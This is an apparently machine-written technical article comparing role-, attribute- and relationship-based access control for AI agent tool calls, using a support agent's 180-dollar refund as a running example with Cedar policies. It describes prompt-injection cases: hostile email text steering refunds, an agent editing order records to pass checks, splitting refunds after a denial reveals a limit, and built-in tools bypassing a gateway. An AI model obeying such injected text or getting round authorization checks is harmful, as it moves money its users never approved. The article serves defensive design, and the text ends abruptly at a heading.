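# Role-, attribute- and relationship-based access control for AI agent tool calls

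## What must be decided before an agent's tool call runs?

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions to pursue a goal. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that make software outside the model read, change or send something. Before a tool call runs, some system has to decide whether to allow it. Role-based, attribute-based and relationship-based access control are three ways of making that decision. Engineers designed all three before language-model agents existed, for people and for conventional programs, where the code fixes in advance which requests the program can make.

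An agent forms its requests only while it runs. A developer gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The model writes a call as text in a set format (refund tool, order 447, 180 dollars), and the runtime, the ordinary program around the model, passes the request to the software that does the work. The result returns to the model, which may then choose another call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) includes both reads and writes among the calls that need authorization, though their consequences differ. It also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

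The simplest arrangement is to write the rules into the model's instructions and let the model decide. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports that most deployed systems do this. It splits the decision into identifying who is asking and determining whether that caller may perform the action. One of its examples is a support chatbot that can issue refunds. However, the model also reads emails, web pages and tool results, and an attacker who controls some of that text can steer the model's calls, which is known as prompt injection. Over eight attack scenarios, the models that Kodathala evaluated in full refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. One developer ran these tests in support of their own gateway, but the argument depends only on the spread between models, not on the exact figures. Surapani and colleagues would use the model's output only as an input to the authorization decision.

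### Identity, permission and the place of the check

Kodathala's two questions follow the old distinction between authentication and authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that receives authorizations, and is therefore the unit of accountability. In an agent system, a principal can be a person, an agent, a task or a service. A valid signature may establish that a request came from the support agent, but deciding whether that agent may refund this order for Alice is a separate and harder problem.

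Two classic rules apply to the second question. Least privilege means giving each principal only the permissions its work requires, and complete mediation means checking every protected operation. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that agents complicate least privilege. For example, an agent preparing a report could process approved records locally, or it could fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task could be done with fewer. Limiting permissions to what the agent's chosen plan needs therefore does not guarantee least privilege. Complete mediation also becomes more demanding, because a single action can trigger effects in other tools, agents and services.

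Two components usually mediate a tool call. An enforcement point intercepts the call, and a decision service determines whether it may proceed. The enforcement point sends the service a question, called a permission check: may this subject do this action to this resource now? *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard from the OpenID AuthZEN working group, defines a format for this check. A request must contain a subject, an action and a resource, and may contain a context such as the time of day. It can include arguments, such as a sum of money, as properties of the action. The service answers true or false, and if the answer is false, the enforcement point must not let the call proceed.

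The standard leaves the policy language and the management of stored data to each implementer, so any of the three models can work behind the same interface. However, as Gazitt and colleagues note, many authorization systems are stateless and rely on the enforcement point to send every attribute that the policy tests. If those attributes are wrong or missing, even a correct policy can produce the wrong decision.

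A decision service also doesn't help when a call bypasses the enforcement point. Kodathala connected two agent runtimes to an external gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools on. The model performed the sensitive action through the built-in tools, and the gateway never received a request.

### Four parties and a confused deputy

In a conventional application, the developer can attach permission to a logged-in user and the object that user wants. With an agent, as Surapani and colleagues observe, different parties may ask for the task, choose the action, hold the credential and receive the request. If Alice asks an agent for a refund, the language model chooses to call the refund tool and sets its arguments. The runtime holds the key to the company's payment system, and the payment system moves the money. If the request contains only the runtime's key, it doesn't identify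 Alice, so the payment system has no basis for refusing a refund that she is not allowed to make.

Security engineers call the resulting failure the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a requester that the requester isn't allowed to do. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on the use of language features. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, so the compiler overwrote the file and the company lost its billing information.

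No component malfunctioned, but the operating system checked the compiler's authority even though the user had requested the write to that file. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one to use for each file.

A support agent is in the same position. It serves many users, so its runtime may well hold a credential that works for every order. Suppose Bob, whose team has nothing to do with order 447, asks the agent for the refund. If only the agent's permissions are checked, and not Bob's, the refund goes through.

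Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and authorize its use, and argued that access lists do not solve the problem. His objection applies to some extent to all three models compared here, because each bases its decision on a named subject. They can stop Bob only if the check covers the user as well as the agent, and only if the user's identity comes from a more reliable source than the agent's own report. Kodathala's gateway therefore ignores which user the runtime reports as active and identifies the user from the latest message with a valid user signature.

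Checking the user as well still leaves a gap. Alice might ask the agent to read a customer's email, and the email might contain an instruction to issue a refund. The refund call would run under Alice's authority, and she may be allowed to refund that order. Kodathala concedes that only argument and rate limits would then restrict the agent. A refund policy therefore needs these limits as well as a list of who may refund what.

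### The refund example

A company runs a support agent that serves many users. Alice asks it to refund 180 dollars on order 447. The refund may run only if six conditions hold:

1. This agent may use the refund tool at all.
2. Alice may refund this order, because her team manages the customer account that owns it.
3. Alice has delegated this to the agent and has not withdrawn the delegation.
4. The amount is at most 250 dollars.
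5. The grant for this task has not expired.
6. Refunds under this task today total at most 1,000 dollars, with this one included.

Conditions 2 and 3 are separate because Alice may have the right to refund the order without having asked this agent to do so. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a principal's authority, meaning the resources it may access and the effects it may produce, from a task grant, which delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. Condition 2 concerns Alice's authority, while conditions 3 and 5 concern the grant. An approval is distinct from both, and is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Condition 1 does not depend on Alice, since the company may keep an agent away from the refund tool regardless of what its users want.

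The conditions also call for different kinds of fact, which live in different places.

| Condition | Kind of fact | What the decision needs | Where the fact usually lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Whether this agent may use the refund tool | The company's configuration of the agent |
| 2 | User and resource | Alice's team, the account it manages, the account that owns order 447 | Staff and customer records |
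| 3 | User and agent | Alice's delegation, and any withdrawal of it | A record of grants |
| 4 | Call arguments | The amount, 180 dollars | The call itself |
| 5 | Context | The present time, to compare with the expiry of the grant | A clock, and the record of grants |
| 6 | History | Earlier refunds under this task today | A running total or a log |

A company could decide condition 1 before any conversation starts. Condition 4 can't be decided until the model has produced a call, because the amount doesn't exist before then. Condition 2 holds because three records link Alice to her team, the team to the account, and the account to the order, not because of any single property of Alice or the order.

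A published policy covers a small part of this decision. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent platform AgentCore, describes a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The rule, written in the policy language Cedar, tests John's username and whether the amount is below 500. Cedar denies whatever no rule permits, so it denies a refund of exactly $500 even though the stated requirement allows it. The error is harmless here, but it shows that a decision service applies the rule as written. The policy also doesn't check which order John is refunding. AWS documents that in AgentCore each tool becomes an action and the gateway in front of the tools is the resource, so order 447 would reach such a rule as one of the call's arguments.

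Condition 6 is different because it depends on other calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example rule that forbids a transfer of funds if the session's transfers over the last five minutes, including the current one, total 3,000 or more. Two transfers of 1,000 within that window go through, but a third does not. The total covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset a similar cap on the number of calls by starting a new session. The limit in the refund example applies to a task over a whole day, so the total must be stored where a new session does not clear it.

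Keeping the total in one place is not enough. Suppose that refunds under the task have reached 800 dollars, and the agent issues two calls of 180 dollars at nearly the same moment. Each check adds 180 to 800, gets 980 and allows the call, but together the calls bring the total to 1,160. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two purchasing agents that each stay within their own limit of one item, while the task permits only one item in all. They propose checking the remaining allowance and reserving part of it in a single indivisible step. If a call to the payment system times out, the refund may or may not have gone through, and a retry could pay the customer twice. They would keep a record of the uncertain request and not treat the money as available until the outcome is known. A valid credential is therefore not enough to allow a call, because the limit may already be spent or the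 grant may no longer be in force.

### The three models

Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, and a subject gets those permissions by holding a role. For example, a company could create a role for refund agents, give it permission to use the refund tool, and assign the support agent to that role.

Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for US federal agencies, define attribute-based access control (ABAC) as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. The policy could compare the refund amount with 250 dollars, or the current time with the expiry of Alice's grant.

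Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) derives permission from a chain of relationships between subject and resource, such as the one linking Alice to order 447 through her team and its customer account. Google's Zanzibar introduced storing these relationships as a graph at large scale, and OpenFGA and SpiceDB implement the same idea.

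## What can role-based access control say about an agent?

An organisation changes its staff more often than it changes what each job involves. RBAC takes advantage of this by having an administrator decide once what a refund clerk may do, and afterwards only add people to that role or remove them. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), written at the US standards institute NIST, gave the idea a formal model. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) arranged it as a core with two optional extensions. This work led to an American national standard in 2004, according to NIST's *RBAC Library*.

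These definitions can be extended to software. Sandhu and colleagues define a user as a human being, but add that the concept can include "intelligent autonomous agents". ANSI's standard, *Role Based Access Control* (2004), limits users to people, but only "for simplicity reasons". A company can therefore enter its support agent as a user, alongside Alice, without changing the RBAC model.

### How the model reaches an answer

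The core model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. A permission approves an operation on one or more objects, such as issuing a refund on order 447. Two many-to-many relations connect the sets:

- UA ⊆ U × R records which users hold which roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R records which permissions belong to which roles.

A session belongs to exactly one user, who activates some or all of their roles in it. The active roles in session s must satisfy roles(s) ⊆ {r | (user(s), r) ∈ UA}, where user(s) is the session's owner.

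The first extension is a role hierarchy, which is a partial order on roles. The notation r ≥ r′ means that r is senior to r′ and inherits its permissions. For example, a refund supervisor may do everything a refund clerk may do. A user may also activate roles junior to the ones they hold.

When session s requests permission p, the decision takes five steps:

1. Look up the session's user and its active roles.
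2. Confirm that the user holds each active role, directly or through a more senior role.
3. Add every role that is junior to an active role.
4. Collect the permissions that PA assigns to all of these roles.
5. Allow the request if p is among them, and deny it otherwise.

The request succeeds exactly when some r ∈ roles(s) and some r′ ≤ r satisfy (p, r′) ∈ PA. This formula has no term for an amount, the time or earlier calls.

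The 2004 standard describes the direction of inheritance correctly in its prose but reverses it in one formula. Li, Byun and Bertino point out in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control* that the formula for a role's authorized permissions includes those of more senior roles. An implementer who followed it literally would give the refund clerk the supervisor's permissions.

The second extension is constraints, the best known being separation of duty. It keeps one person from completing a sensitive transaction alone, for example by both initiating and authorizing a payment. In the standard, a constraint is defined by a set of roles and a number n. Under static separation, no user may be authorized for n or more of the roles. Under dynamic separation, a user may hold all of them but may not activate n or more in the same session. These constraints limit role assignment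 and activation, so they add no step to the decision on each call.

### The refund example with roles

A refund agent role settles condition 1, whether the agent may use the tool at all, through the role's stored permission to use the tool and the support agent's stored membership in the role. However, the procedure also allows the call when Bob makes the request, because the session belongs to the agent and contains nothing about Bob. Opening the session in Alice's name instead leaves the agent out of the decision, because a session has only one user.

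Condition 2 requires that Alice's team manages the account that owns order 447. Core RBAC has no relation between orders and accounts, or between accounts and teams. The company can instead create a role for each account, give each role permission to refund that account's orders, and assign Alice to the roles for her team's accounts. Every new order then needs another entry in PA, unless the system supports a generic permission for all orders of an account. Sandhu and colleagues allow such generic permissions but leave the details to the implementation.

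Role-based access control also handles Alice's delegation (condition 3) awkwardly. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model, users cannot pass on permissions at their own discretion, so an administrator would have to record Alice's grant for her. Later role-delegation models let users delegate.

Role-based access control can partly handle the 250-dollar limit. In their 1992 paper, Ferraiolo and Kuhn attach roles to transactions, meaning a program together with the data it uses, rather than to plain reads and writes. A bank teller and an accounting supervisor may need the same access to a savings file, but the teller runs a deposit program and the supervisor runs a correction program. A company could likewise give the agent a small-refund tool whose code rejects anything above 250 dollars, and reserve a general refund tool for supervisors. The role then determines which tool the agent may call, but the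 limit is in the tool's code, so changing it means changing the tool rather than the access policy.

Conditions 5 and 6 are further outside the core model. An administrator or a scheduled job can remove a role when a grant expires, but the decision procedure does not check the time. It also does not keep a running total of refunds. Sandhu and colleagues explicitly place control over sequences of operations outside RBAC, and suggest layering other forms of access control on top.

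Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rule leaves room for such a layer. A subject can execute a transaction *only if* its active role is authorized for it, so having the right role is necessary but may not be sufficient. They give the example of a trainee supervisor who is allowed fewer transactions than the role normally permits. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec describes a companion standard, RPE, that lets a potentially wide variety of constraints affect the decision. A system with those additions could check all six conditions, but most of the checking would happen outside the role relations.

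### How many roles would agents need?

The usual objection to RBAC is role explosion, in which the number of roles grows until nobody can manage them. Agents can add to this growth because each pair of agent and user may need its own role. If a company has 40 agents and 500 users, and any agent may work for any user, there are 40 × 500 = 20,000 pairs. If each pair needs a different set of permissions and acts through a single role, the company needs 20,000 roles.

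This is an upper limit because pairs with identical permissions can share a role. If the 20,000 pairs have only 60 distinct permission sets, 60 roles are enough. Activating several roles at once also reduces the count. With 30 permissions in total, the company could create 30 roles with one permission each and assign each pair the roles it needs. However, the list of assignments would then grow instead of the list of roles, and the roles would no longer correspond to jobs.

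A more natural solution is to define one role for each agent and one for each user, 540 in total. These roles contain all the necessary information if each pair may do exactly what both the agent and the user may do. But core RBAC gives a session the union of its active roles' permissions, so activating Alice's role and the agent's role together allows anything that *either* may do. Restricting the agent to what both may do requires a second check and a rule that both checks must succeed.

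There is less evidence of role explosion in real organisations than the popularity of the phrase suggests. Sandhu and colleagues write that large systems can have hundreds or thousands of roles, but they give no measurement. They also draw on a NIST study of 28 organisations, but the findings they report from it are about why organisations control access and how fast roles change, not how many roles there are. The arithmetic shows how the number of roles can grow in a badly matched design, but not how often companies reach such numbers.

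### Review, constraints and sessions

RBAC has a limited vocabulary, but it makes permissions easy to review. To find which agents can issue refunds, an auditor lists the roles that have the permission and then the members of those roles. Sandhu and colleagues treat ease of review as part of the definition of a role, whose members should be about as easy to find as its permissions. Unix groups often fail this test because finding what a group can access may require searching the whole file system. The standard specifies functions for these reviews as well as for the access decision.

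Roles may save less administrative work for agents than for staff. The NIST study found that a role's permissions tend to change more slowly than its membership, which is why defining them once saves work. A support agent, however, may keep the same role for months while the permissions it needs change with every request.

Separation of duty carries over to agents, but an agent can also let one person get around it. Sandhu and colleagues warn that the constraint fails when one person has two user identifiers, and an agent's identifier can easily serve as the second. If Alice initiates a payment and an agent following her instructions authorizes it, the records show two users and no violation.

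The other weakness is that the standard's dynamic constraint only prevents conflicting roles from being active together in one session. An agent can therefore initiate a payment in one session and authorize it in another without violating the constraint. The dynamic rule that Ferraiolo and Kuhn described would forbid this, because under it nobody may authorize a payment that they initiated, whichever roles they hold.

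Role activation is probably the most useful part of the model for agents. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need, for every task. With sessions, the support agent could hold both an order-reader role and a refund role, but start each conversation with only the order-reader role active. Text that an attacker planted in an email could then cause a refund only if something activated the refund role.

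That exception is serious because the core model lets the user choose which roles to activate. If the user is the agent, the language model could activate the refund role in response to the same malicious instruction that leads it to attempt the refund. Role activation therefore works as a defence only if a component outside the language model controls it.

Li and colleagues would also prefer that each session activate only one role, which the standard does not accommodate. Under that limit, a reviewer only has to examine each role separately. If an agent could activate any selection of its ten roles, the reviewer would have to consider 1,023 combinations. The limit also means that an administrator must deliberately create a new role to combine others, so an overly powerful combination is visible in the list of roles.

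### Parameterised roles

Roles in the core model are often, and fairly, criticised as too static and too coarse for agents. Parameterised roles, which have a variable in their definition, remove part of this problem. Instead of defining a separate role for each customer account, the company defines account manager(*a*) once, with permission to refund any order that belongs to account *a*. Alice holds account manager(12) if her team manages account 12. Similarly, the company could define refund agent(*limit*) and assign it to the support agent with a limit of 250 dollars.

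Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed an optional fourth rule that checks the role, the program, the object and the mode of access together. With this rule, a system can let a doctor write to a prescription file that a pharmacist may only read.

Parameters reduce the number of role definitions, but someone still has to record which accounts Alice manages, and the 20,000 agent-user pairs are still 20,000 possible assignments. Access decisions also change, because the system must look up which account owns order 447 to apply account manager(12) and read the amount in the call to apply refund agent(250). Parameterised roles can therefore handle conditions 2 and 4, but only by testing attributes of the resource and the request, which is what defines ABAC. Review becomes harder too, because the list of people who may refund order 447 now depends on which account currently owns the order as well as on the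 role tables.

### Choosing permissions for each task

Another response is to keep the permission groups fixed and choose among them for each task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents connected to a user's own accounts, such as Gmail or Slack. Its groups are OAuth scopes. OAuth is a standard that lets an application use someone's account without their password, and each scope names a set of methods that the application may call. Zhu and colleagues take the idea of a hierarchy from RBAC and place one scope below another if its methods are a subset of the other's. Inheritance works as it does between roles, but the scopes are not roles in the full sense because they don't correspond to jobs.

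MiniScope starts the agent with no permissions. The agent submits a plan, and a solver selects scopes that cover every call in it. The user can refuse the new scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. A separate checker then intercepts each call, compares it with the granted scopes, and attaches the user's real credentials only if the call is permitted. Zhou and Zhang describe this mechanism as role selection, which depends on how finely the roles divide the permissions.

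Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can expose more methods than necessary, because some methods work under more than one branch of the hierarchy. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods do. Suppose a plan needs methods *a* and *b*. Scope A allows *a* and two other methods, scope B allows *b* and another two, and scope C allows *a*, *b* and two others. Picking scopes call by call selects A and B, which together expose six methods, while C covers both calls and exposes only four. MiniScope therefore solves an integer program that minimises Σ cost(v)·x(v), subject to every planned call being covered, where cost(v) is the number of methods scope v allows and x(v) is 1 if the solver selects v and 0 otherwise.

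More than one scope can have the smallest cost. If scope D, like C, allows *a* and *b*, plus two methods that C lacks, then C and D tie, and neither contains the other. One might add deleting messages while the other adds only reading. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their optimum is unique. Their method does let developers replace the cost function, so a company could give deletion a higher cost.

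Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model generated for ten real applications, with between 5 and 84 scopes each. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the running time. When language models from 2024 and 2025 chose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the optimal set in 70 to 83% of cases and open-source models in 20 to 34%. The reference answer was MiniScope's own solution, so these percentages measure agreement with its solver, not the safety of either choice.

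The comparison with deployed products is more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their advertised tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 were enough. The extra permissions allowed it to modify and delete email, although the interface offered only reading.

The effect on users is less certain. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, the system asked for confirmation on 18 to 60% of them, depending on the simulated user's habits. The evaluation involved no real users and did not measure how often attacks succeeded.

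MiniScope shows that role-like groups can change with the task, so the claim that roles are too static for agents is too strong. The criticism that roles are too coarse is more convincing. Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents must cover a call's arguments and the data it returns, as well as the choice of tool. MiniScope does not check arguments, so if a scope allows refunds, an attacker can change the order or the amount and stay within the scope. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a future version could read the planned arguments and, for instance, limit a Slack permission to one recipient. They left this out by default because they expected that so many detailed requests would lead users to approve them unread.

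## What can attribute-based access control say about an agent?

A role that permits refunds allows both an $18 refund and an $18,000 one. ABAC can distinguish them because its rules test values. Hu and colleagues define an attribute as a name-value pair, such as *team = north*, that describes the subject, the resource or the environment. Environment attributes, such as the time, don't depend on the subject or the resource. A rule takes these attributes and the requested action and returns true or false.

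A role can also serve as an attribute, and Hu and colleagues regard RBAC as in some ways a special case of ABAC. In practice, an RBAC administrator links a subject to its permissions before any request, whereas an ABAC system works out the link when the request arrives. A company using ABAC can therefore add a new employee or a new order without changing any rule, as long as someone records the right attributes.

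### Permit, forbid and default deny

Several rules can apply to the same request and disagree. Hu and colleagues expect each organisation to set its own policy for resolving such conflicts, whereas Cedar, the policy language in AWS's refund example, has a fixed method. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe two kinds of rule, permit and forbid, and a procedure that works as follows:

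1. The application supplies the subject, action, resource and context of the request, along with the attributes that the rules need.
2. The engine evaluates each relevant rule and gets true, false or an error.
3. If any forbid rule is true, the answer is deny.
4. Otherwise, if at least one permit rule is true, the answer is allow.
5. Otherwise, the answer is deny.

If evaluating a Cedar rule causes an error, the rule is neither true nor false, so the engine ignores it. The order of the rules doesn't matter because evaluating a rule has no side effects. Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved that it denies a request whenever a forbid rule is true and allows one only if a permit rule is true.

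### The refund example with attributes

The company could write its refund policy as a single Cedar rule. In the version below, the numbers on the right mark the six conditions, amounts are in dollars, and times are whole numbers on a 24-hour clock. The context is a record of facts about this request.

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",                    // 1
  action == Action::"refund",
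  resource
) when {
  context.user.teams.contains(resource.team) &&     // 2
  context.grant.user == context.user &&             // 3
  context.grant.agent == principal &&               // 3
  context.grant.tool == "refund" &&                 // 3
  !context.grant.withdrawn &&                       // 3
  context.amount <= 250 &&                          // 4
  context.now < context.grant.expires &&            // 5
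  context.refundedToday + context.amount <= 1000    // 6
};
```

Suppose that Alice belongs to the north team, which manages the account that owns order 447. It is 14:30, her grant expires at 15:00, and today's refunds under the task total 640 dollars. The 180-dollar refund is within the 250-dollar limit, the grant is still valid, and the new total of 820 dollars is within the daily limit. The other conditions are also true, so Cedar allows the refund. At 15:10, condition 5 would fail because the grant would have expired. If earlier refunds had reached 850 dollars, the new total would be 1,030 dollars and condition 6 would fail. If Bob made the request, condition 2 would fail because his teams don't include north.

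According to Hu and colleagues, only the rule language and the available attributes limit what an ABAC policy can express. The refund rule depends heavily on the available attributes. Conditions 4 and 5 are direct comparisons, but condition 2 works only if someone supplies Alice's teams and the order's managing team. Condition 6 needs a counter outside the policy, because a Cedar rule cannot change stored data.

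*Cedar Authorization*, from the agent framework Strands Agents, describes a component that evaluates Cedar rules before each tool call. According to the framework's code reference, the component saves the number of calls in the agent's state and passes it to the rules as context. Developers can add other values, such as a sum of money. However, a count saved with one agent's session has the same weakness as AWS's session totals.

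### When an attribute is missing

If Alice's grant has no recorded expiry time, the test for condition 5 produces an error. Cedar ignores the permit rule and, with no other rule to allow the refund, denies it. A missing attribute in a forbid rule has the opposite effect. Suppose the company adds a rule against refunds on disputed orders:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
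when { resource.disputed };
```

If the record for order 447 has no *disputed* attribute, this rule produces an error and Cedar ignores it. The permit rule still applies, so the refund goes through. The blog One Cloud Please gives a similar example, in which a forbid rule blocks connections to an admin endpoint unless *viaAdminNetwork* is true. For calls from outside the admin network, the application omits that key instead of setting it to false. The forbid rule then produces an error, so Cedar ignores it and allows the connection.

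The company can avoid this by testing for the attribute first:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { resource has disputed && resource.disputed == false };
```

The refund can now proceed only if the record explicitly shows that there is no dispute. The enforcement point can also refuse any call whose evaluation produced an error, because Cedar reports errors alongside its decision.

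Cedar also has a validator that checks rules against a schema, the company's declaration of which attributes exist. If the schema marks *disputed* as optional, the validator rejects the first version of the rule because it doesn't check that the attribute is present. If the schema marks it as required, the validator accepts that version and relies on every order having the attribute. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) therefore says that validated rules are guaranteed to be free of type errors only when requests conform to the schema.

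Missing data is harder to detect when an attribute can have several values. *PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) gives the example of company A, which lets its workers read confidential files unless they also work for its competitor B. Someone who works for both can gain access by hiding the job at B. Because the request still names one employer, a test for a missing attribute does not detect the omission. The paper calls this a partial attribute-hiding attack and proposes restrictions on policies so that hiding an attribute cannot produce a more favourable decision.

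An agent's runtime could cause the same failure by accident, for example by sending only the first page of an order's flags when "disputed" is on the second. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) describes this weakness in XACML, an older standard for authorization policies. If the component that collects attributes misses some, the decision service evaluates the incomplete request as if it were complete.

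### Who vouches for each value?

With an access list, the resource's owner decides who is on it, whereas ABAC requires trust in many authorities. In Hu and colleagues' example, human resources might be responsible for names and the security department for clearances. They add that people should not be able to alter their own clearance, and that subjects must not be able to change a resource's attributes to influence an access decision.

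The requirement about resources is harder to meet with agents, because their tools may write to the same records that the rules depend on. If the support agent is allowed to edit orders, an injected instruction could make it mark order 447 as undisputed and then refund it, and each call would pass its own check. The company therefore has to prevent the agent's tools from editing the attributes used in refund decisions.

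The ABAC definition has no obvious place for a call's arguments. Hu and colleagues mention attributes of the requested operation in their abstract, but later state that operations have no attributes. The AuthZEN standard lets a request attach the refund amount to the action, but the refund rule above reads it from the context. The context also holds environment values such as the time, which Hu and colleagues want to be tamper-proof, whereas the language model writes the amount itself.

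A rule can rely on the payment amount in a call even though the model writes it, because the payment system pays whatever amount the call specifies. A model cannot pay out 400 dollars by writing 180. A limit on the amount therefore works even if the model has read hostile text, provided that the call cannot change after the check. *PACE* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, stores a copy of the arguments first and uses only that copy in later steps.

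A rule can't safely rely on an argument that merely reports a fact, because the model writes the argument. If the refund tool had a *user* or *team* argument, the model could enter whatever value satisfied the rule. The decision service therefore usually fetches such facts from a trusted source, but some designs depend on software beside the agent. *AgentGuard* (2026), an ABAC framework for agents, uses a client that sends contextual information about each call to a server, and developers can add it with about ten lines of code. The server's rules are then only as reliable as the information the client sends.

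Crampton and Morisset distinguish attributes "pushed" with a request from those "pulled" from an authoritative source. A system can safely push a list of Alice's teams in a signed login token, but the signature does not keep the list current. If she leaves the north team at ten o'clock, a token issued at nine still lists it, and condition 2 still passes. Pulling the list for each call avoids this but requires an extra lookup. Systems that cache the result to save time can again use an outdated list.

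Even if all six conditions hold, the order number may have come from a hostile email rather than from Alice. Some systems therefore track where each argument came from. *ToolFence* (2026) labels an argument as coming from the user, a named tool's output or the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, suggests that a search tool might accept arguments from untrusted web pages, while a tool that updates a database might require the user's intent, a verified tool output or explicit approval.

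A company could treat the label as another attribute and require the order number to come from Alice's own message, but that rule would also block a legitimate request such as "refund the order in this email". *ToolFence* handles more requests than a fixed rule because it allows for values that the user asked the agent to find. However, the decision again depends partly on a language model, which judges whether the call fits the request. *ToolFence* denies uncertain cases by default.

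### Relationships as attributes

Condition 2 takes only one line because someone has already recorded the managing team as an attribute of order 447. If the order's account moves to another team, the company must either update the attribute on all of that account's orders or compute it for each request.

In Cutler and colleagues' design, the application gives Cedar the parts of its data that the decision needs. Cedar can follow membership links, for example from a user to a team and then to a larger team, but only if the application has supplied them.

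A missing link can be harder to spot than a missing attribute. Cedar's membership test returns false, without an error, when it finds no link. One of Cutler and colleagues' example rules forbids interns from creating task lists. If the application failed to supply an intern's team membership, the rule would not apply and the diagnostics would show no error. ReBAC stores the links and follows them itself, so the application has less to prepare, but it also depends on those links being complete.

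### What can this agent reach?

An auditor can read who has access to a resource from role assignments, but attribute rules don't contain such a list. Hu and colleagues warn that finding everyone with access may require a simulated request for every known subject. Checking which of 10,000 orders the support agent could refund for each of 500 users would take 5 million simulated requests, and the results would apply only to the refund amount and time used in those requests.

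Partial evaluation can avoid most of that work. The engine fills in the values it already has and simplifies the rest of the rule. In the example at 14:30, the auditor knows the agent, Alice's teams and grant, the time, and the 640 dollars already refunded. Condition 6 reduces to an amount of at most 360 dollars, which the 250-dollar limit makes redundant. The permit rule then requires only that one of Alice's teams manage the order and that the amount be at most 250 dollars. The forbid rule excludes disputed orders. A database can now find the eligible orders with one query, although the result may change when the records do.

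Auditors can also analyse the rules without any company data. Cutler and colleagues translate Cedar policies into logical formulas and use an automated solver to check whether two sets of rules ever produce different decisions, and the solver provides an example if they do. For the policies in their evaluation, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. A company could use this to confirm that a rewritten refund policy allows the same calls as before. The analysis would not show which orders the agent can refund today, because that depends on the records.

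### Attribute rules in an agent loop

Windley's *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) describes a working demonstration in which attribute rules check every tool call. Windley added an enforcement point to the agent framework OpenClaw, immediately before it runs a tool. The enforcement point sends each proposed call to a separate decision service that uses Cedar. The rules permit safe reads and block both changes to protected resources and actions outside the scope or conditions of a delegation.

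When Cedar denies a call, the tool does not run, but the agent continues. The agent receives the reason for the denial and, where appropriate, a hint about what might be allowed. It can then choose a safer action, ask for approval or give up. The rules can also permit a previously denied action once further conditions are met.

The demonstration shows that a developer can add these checks to an existing agent framework without putting authorization logic in the agent. Windley describes the policies as intentionally simple and not ready for production, and reports no measurements of attacks, delays or wrongful denials. His criticism of RBAC is also too broad. He presents it as deciding once and assuming the decision holds, but core RBAC checks the active roles on every request.

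Two sequels extend the demonstration. In *Beyond Denial* (2026), the agent uses partial evaluation to learn what the rules allow before it plans, and the enforcement point still checks each action. In *Delegation as Data* (2026), an agent gives a subagent limited authority by adding data, without changing the rules. The refund rule similarly treats Alice's grant as data, so a new grant doesn't require a new rule.

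Explaining denials to an agent helps it plan, but can also help an attacker. Hu and colleagues suggest that some organisations might limit who can see which rules apply, to make it harder for unauthorized subjects to manipulate attributes. If an agent follows an injected instruction to refund 400 dollars and the denial includes the 250-dollar limit, the agent might try two refunds of 200 dollars instead. With 640 dollars already refunded that day, the first would go through, bringing the total to 840, but the second would fail condition 6 because it would bring the total to 1,040.

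## How does relationship-based access control answer a permission check?

ReBAC determines whether Alice may refund order 447 by following stored links between the order, its customer account, the team that manages the account, and Alice.

Carrie Gates coined the term "relationship-based access control" (ReBAC) in 2007, when she argued that the social websites of the time needed access control based on relationships between people. Some recent work on agents traces the model to Google's Zanzibar, which Pang, Caceres and colleagues described publicly in *Zanzibar* (2019). For example, Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, writes that ReBAC "originates from" Zanzibar. Pang and colleagues don't claim the idea as their own, and write that most elements of their design have roots in previous research.

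### From friends of friends to orders and accounts

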